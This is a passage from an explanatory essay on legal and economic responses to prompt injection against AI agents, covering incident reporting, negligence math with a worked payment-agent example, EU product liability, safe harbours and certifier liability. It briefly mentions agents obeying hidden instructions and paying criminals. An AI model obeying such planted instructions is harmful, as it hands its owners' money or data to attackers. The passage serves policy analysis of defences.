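Edelman suggested making certifiers publish the complaints they receive, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. For AI agents, published incident reports would usefully supplement test results because they would cover real attacks. They would still be incomplete, because many owners never find out that their agent obeyed a hidden instruction.

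### Should compliance protect a firm from being sued?

The last option is to let firms choose their own defences and make them pay for the harm they cause. This needs no official to predict next year's attacks. American courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution, B, with the loss it would be expected to prevent. A firm is negligent if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L,

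where P is the probability of the harm and L is its size.

Suppose the investment company's payment agent handles clients' money. The filter costs £15,000 and reduces the expected loss by £18.3 million, so omitting it would be negligent. Switching the agent off is also a precaution, which would cost the company £2 million in lost benefits and prevent the remaining £31.7 million of expected losses. The company would therefore be negligent if it kept the agent running, even with the filter. A court that asked only whether the company had a filter would wrongly find that it had not been negligent.

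Liability also has weaknesses. It applies only after the harm, and victims may be unable to show what caused their loss. A firm also can't pay more than it owns. If the investment company had only £1 million, it would run the agent, because it would expect to gain £2 million and lose about £630,000. Compulsory insurance could solve this if insurers were willing to offer it, because an insurer that expected to pay £31.7 million would charge more than the agent is worth.

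In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers software, and victims don't have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account, and a developer owes just as much if a criminal was also involved. A developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale, but that would be hard to argue for prompt injection, which developers have known about since 2022. Only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data, so a company whose agent pays a criminal would have to rely on its contract or on ordinary negligence law.

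Some laws offer firms a safe harbour, which protects them from certain claims if they followed an approved standard. Under an Ohio law of 2018, a business facing a negligence claim over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Following the payment card standard counts only if the business also conforms to another recognised framework. Safe harbours are attractive because they reward firms for investing in security before anything goes wrong and let a small business find out in advance what the law expects of it.

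For AI agents, giving firms with a certified defence full legal protection would be a mistake. A firm could keep that protection after a new attack had made its defence worthless, leaving victims to bear the loss. It would also have less reason to do anything the standard didn't mention. Worse, a firm that had bought a filter for legal protection could give its agent more access, knowing that somebody else would pay if the filter failed. The law would then cause the extra risk-taking that critics of partial defences fear, even if nobody at the firm believed the filter was perfect.

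A more reasonable rule would treat compliance as evidence of care that a court can weigh with the other evidence. If lawmakers want to offer more, they could exempt a firm from punitive damages, the extra sums some courts award as punishment, while still making it compensate its victims. The firm should have to show that it used the certified version, kept the agent's powers within the certified limits and responded promptly to known attacks. Certifiers should face some liability too. Edelman proposed holding them liable when they negligently certify a bad applicant, which would give them a reason to turn down the fee.
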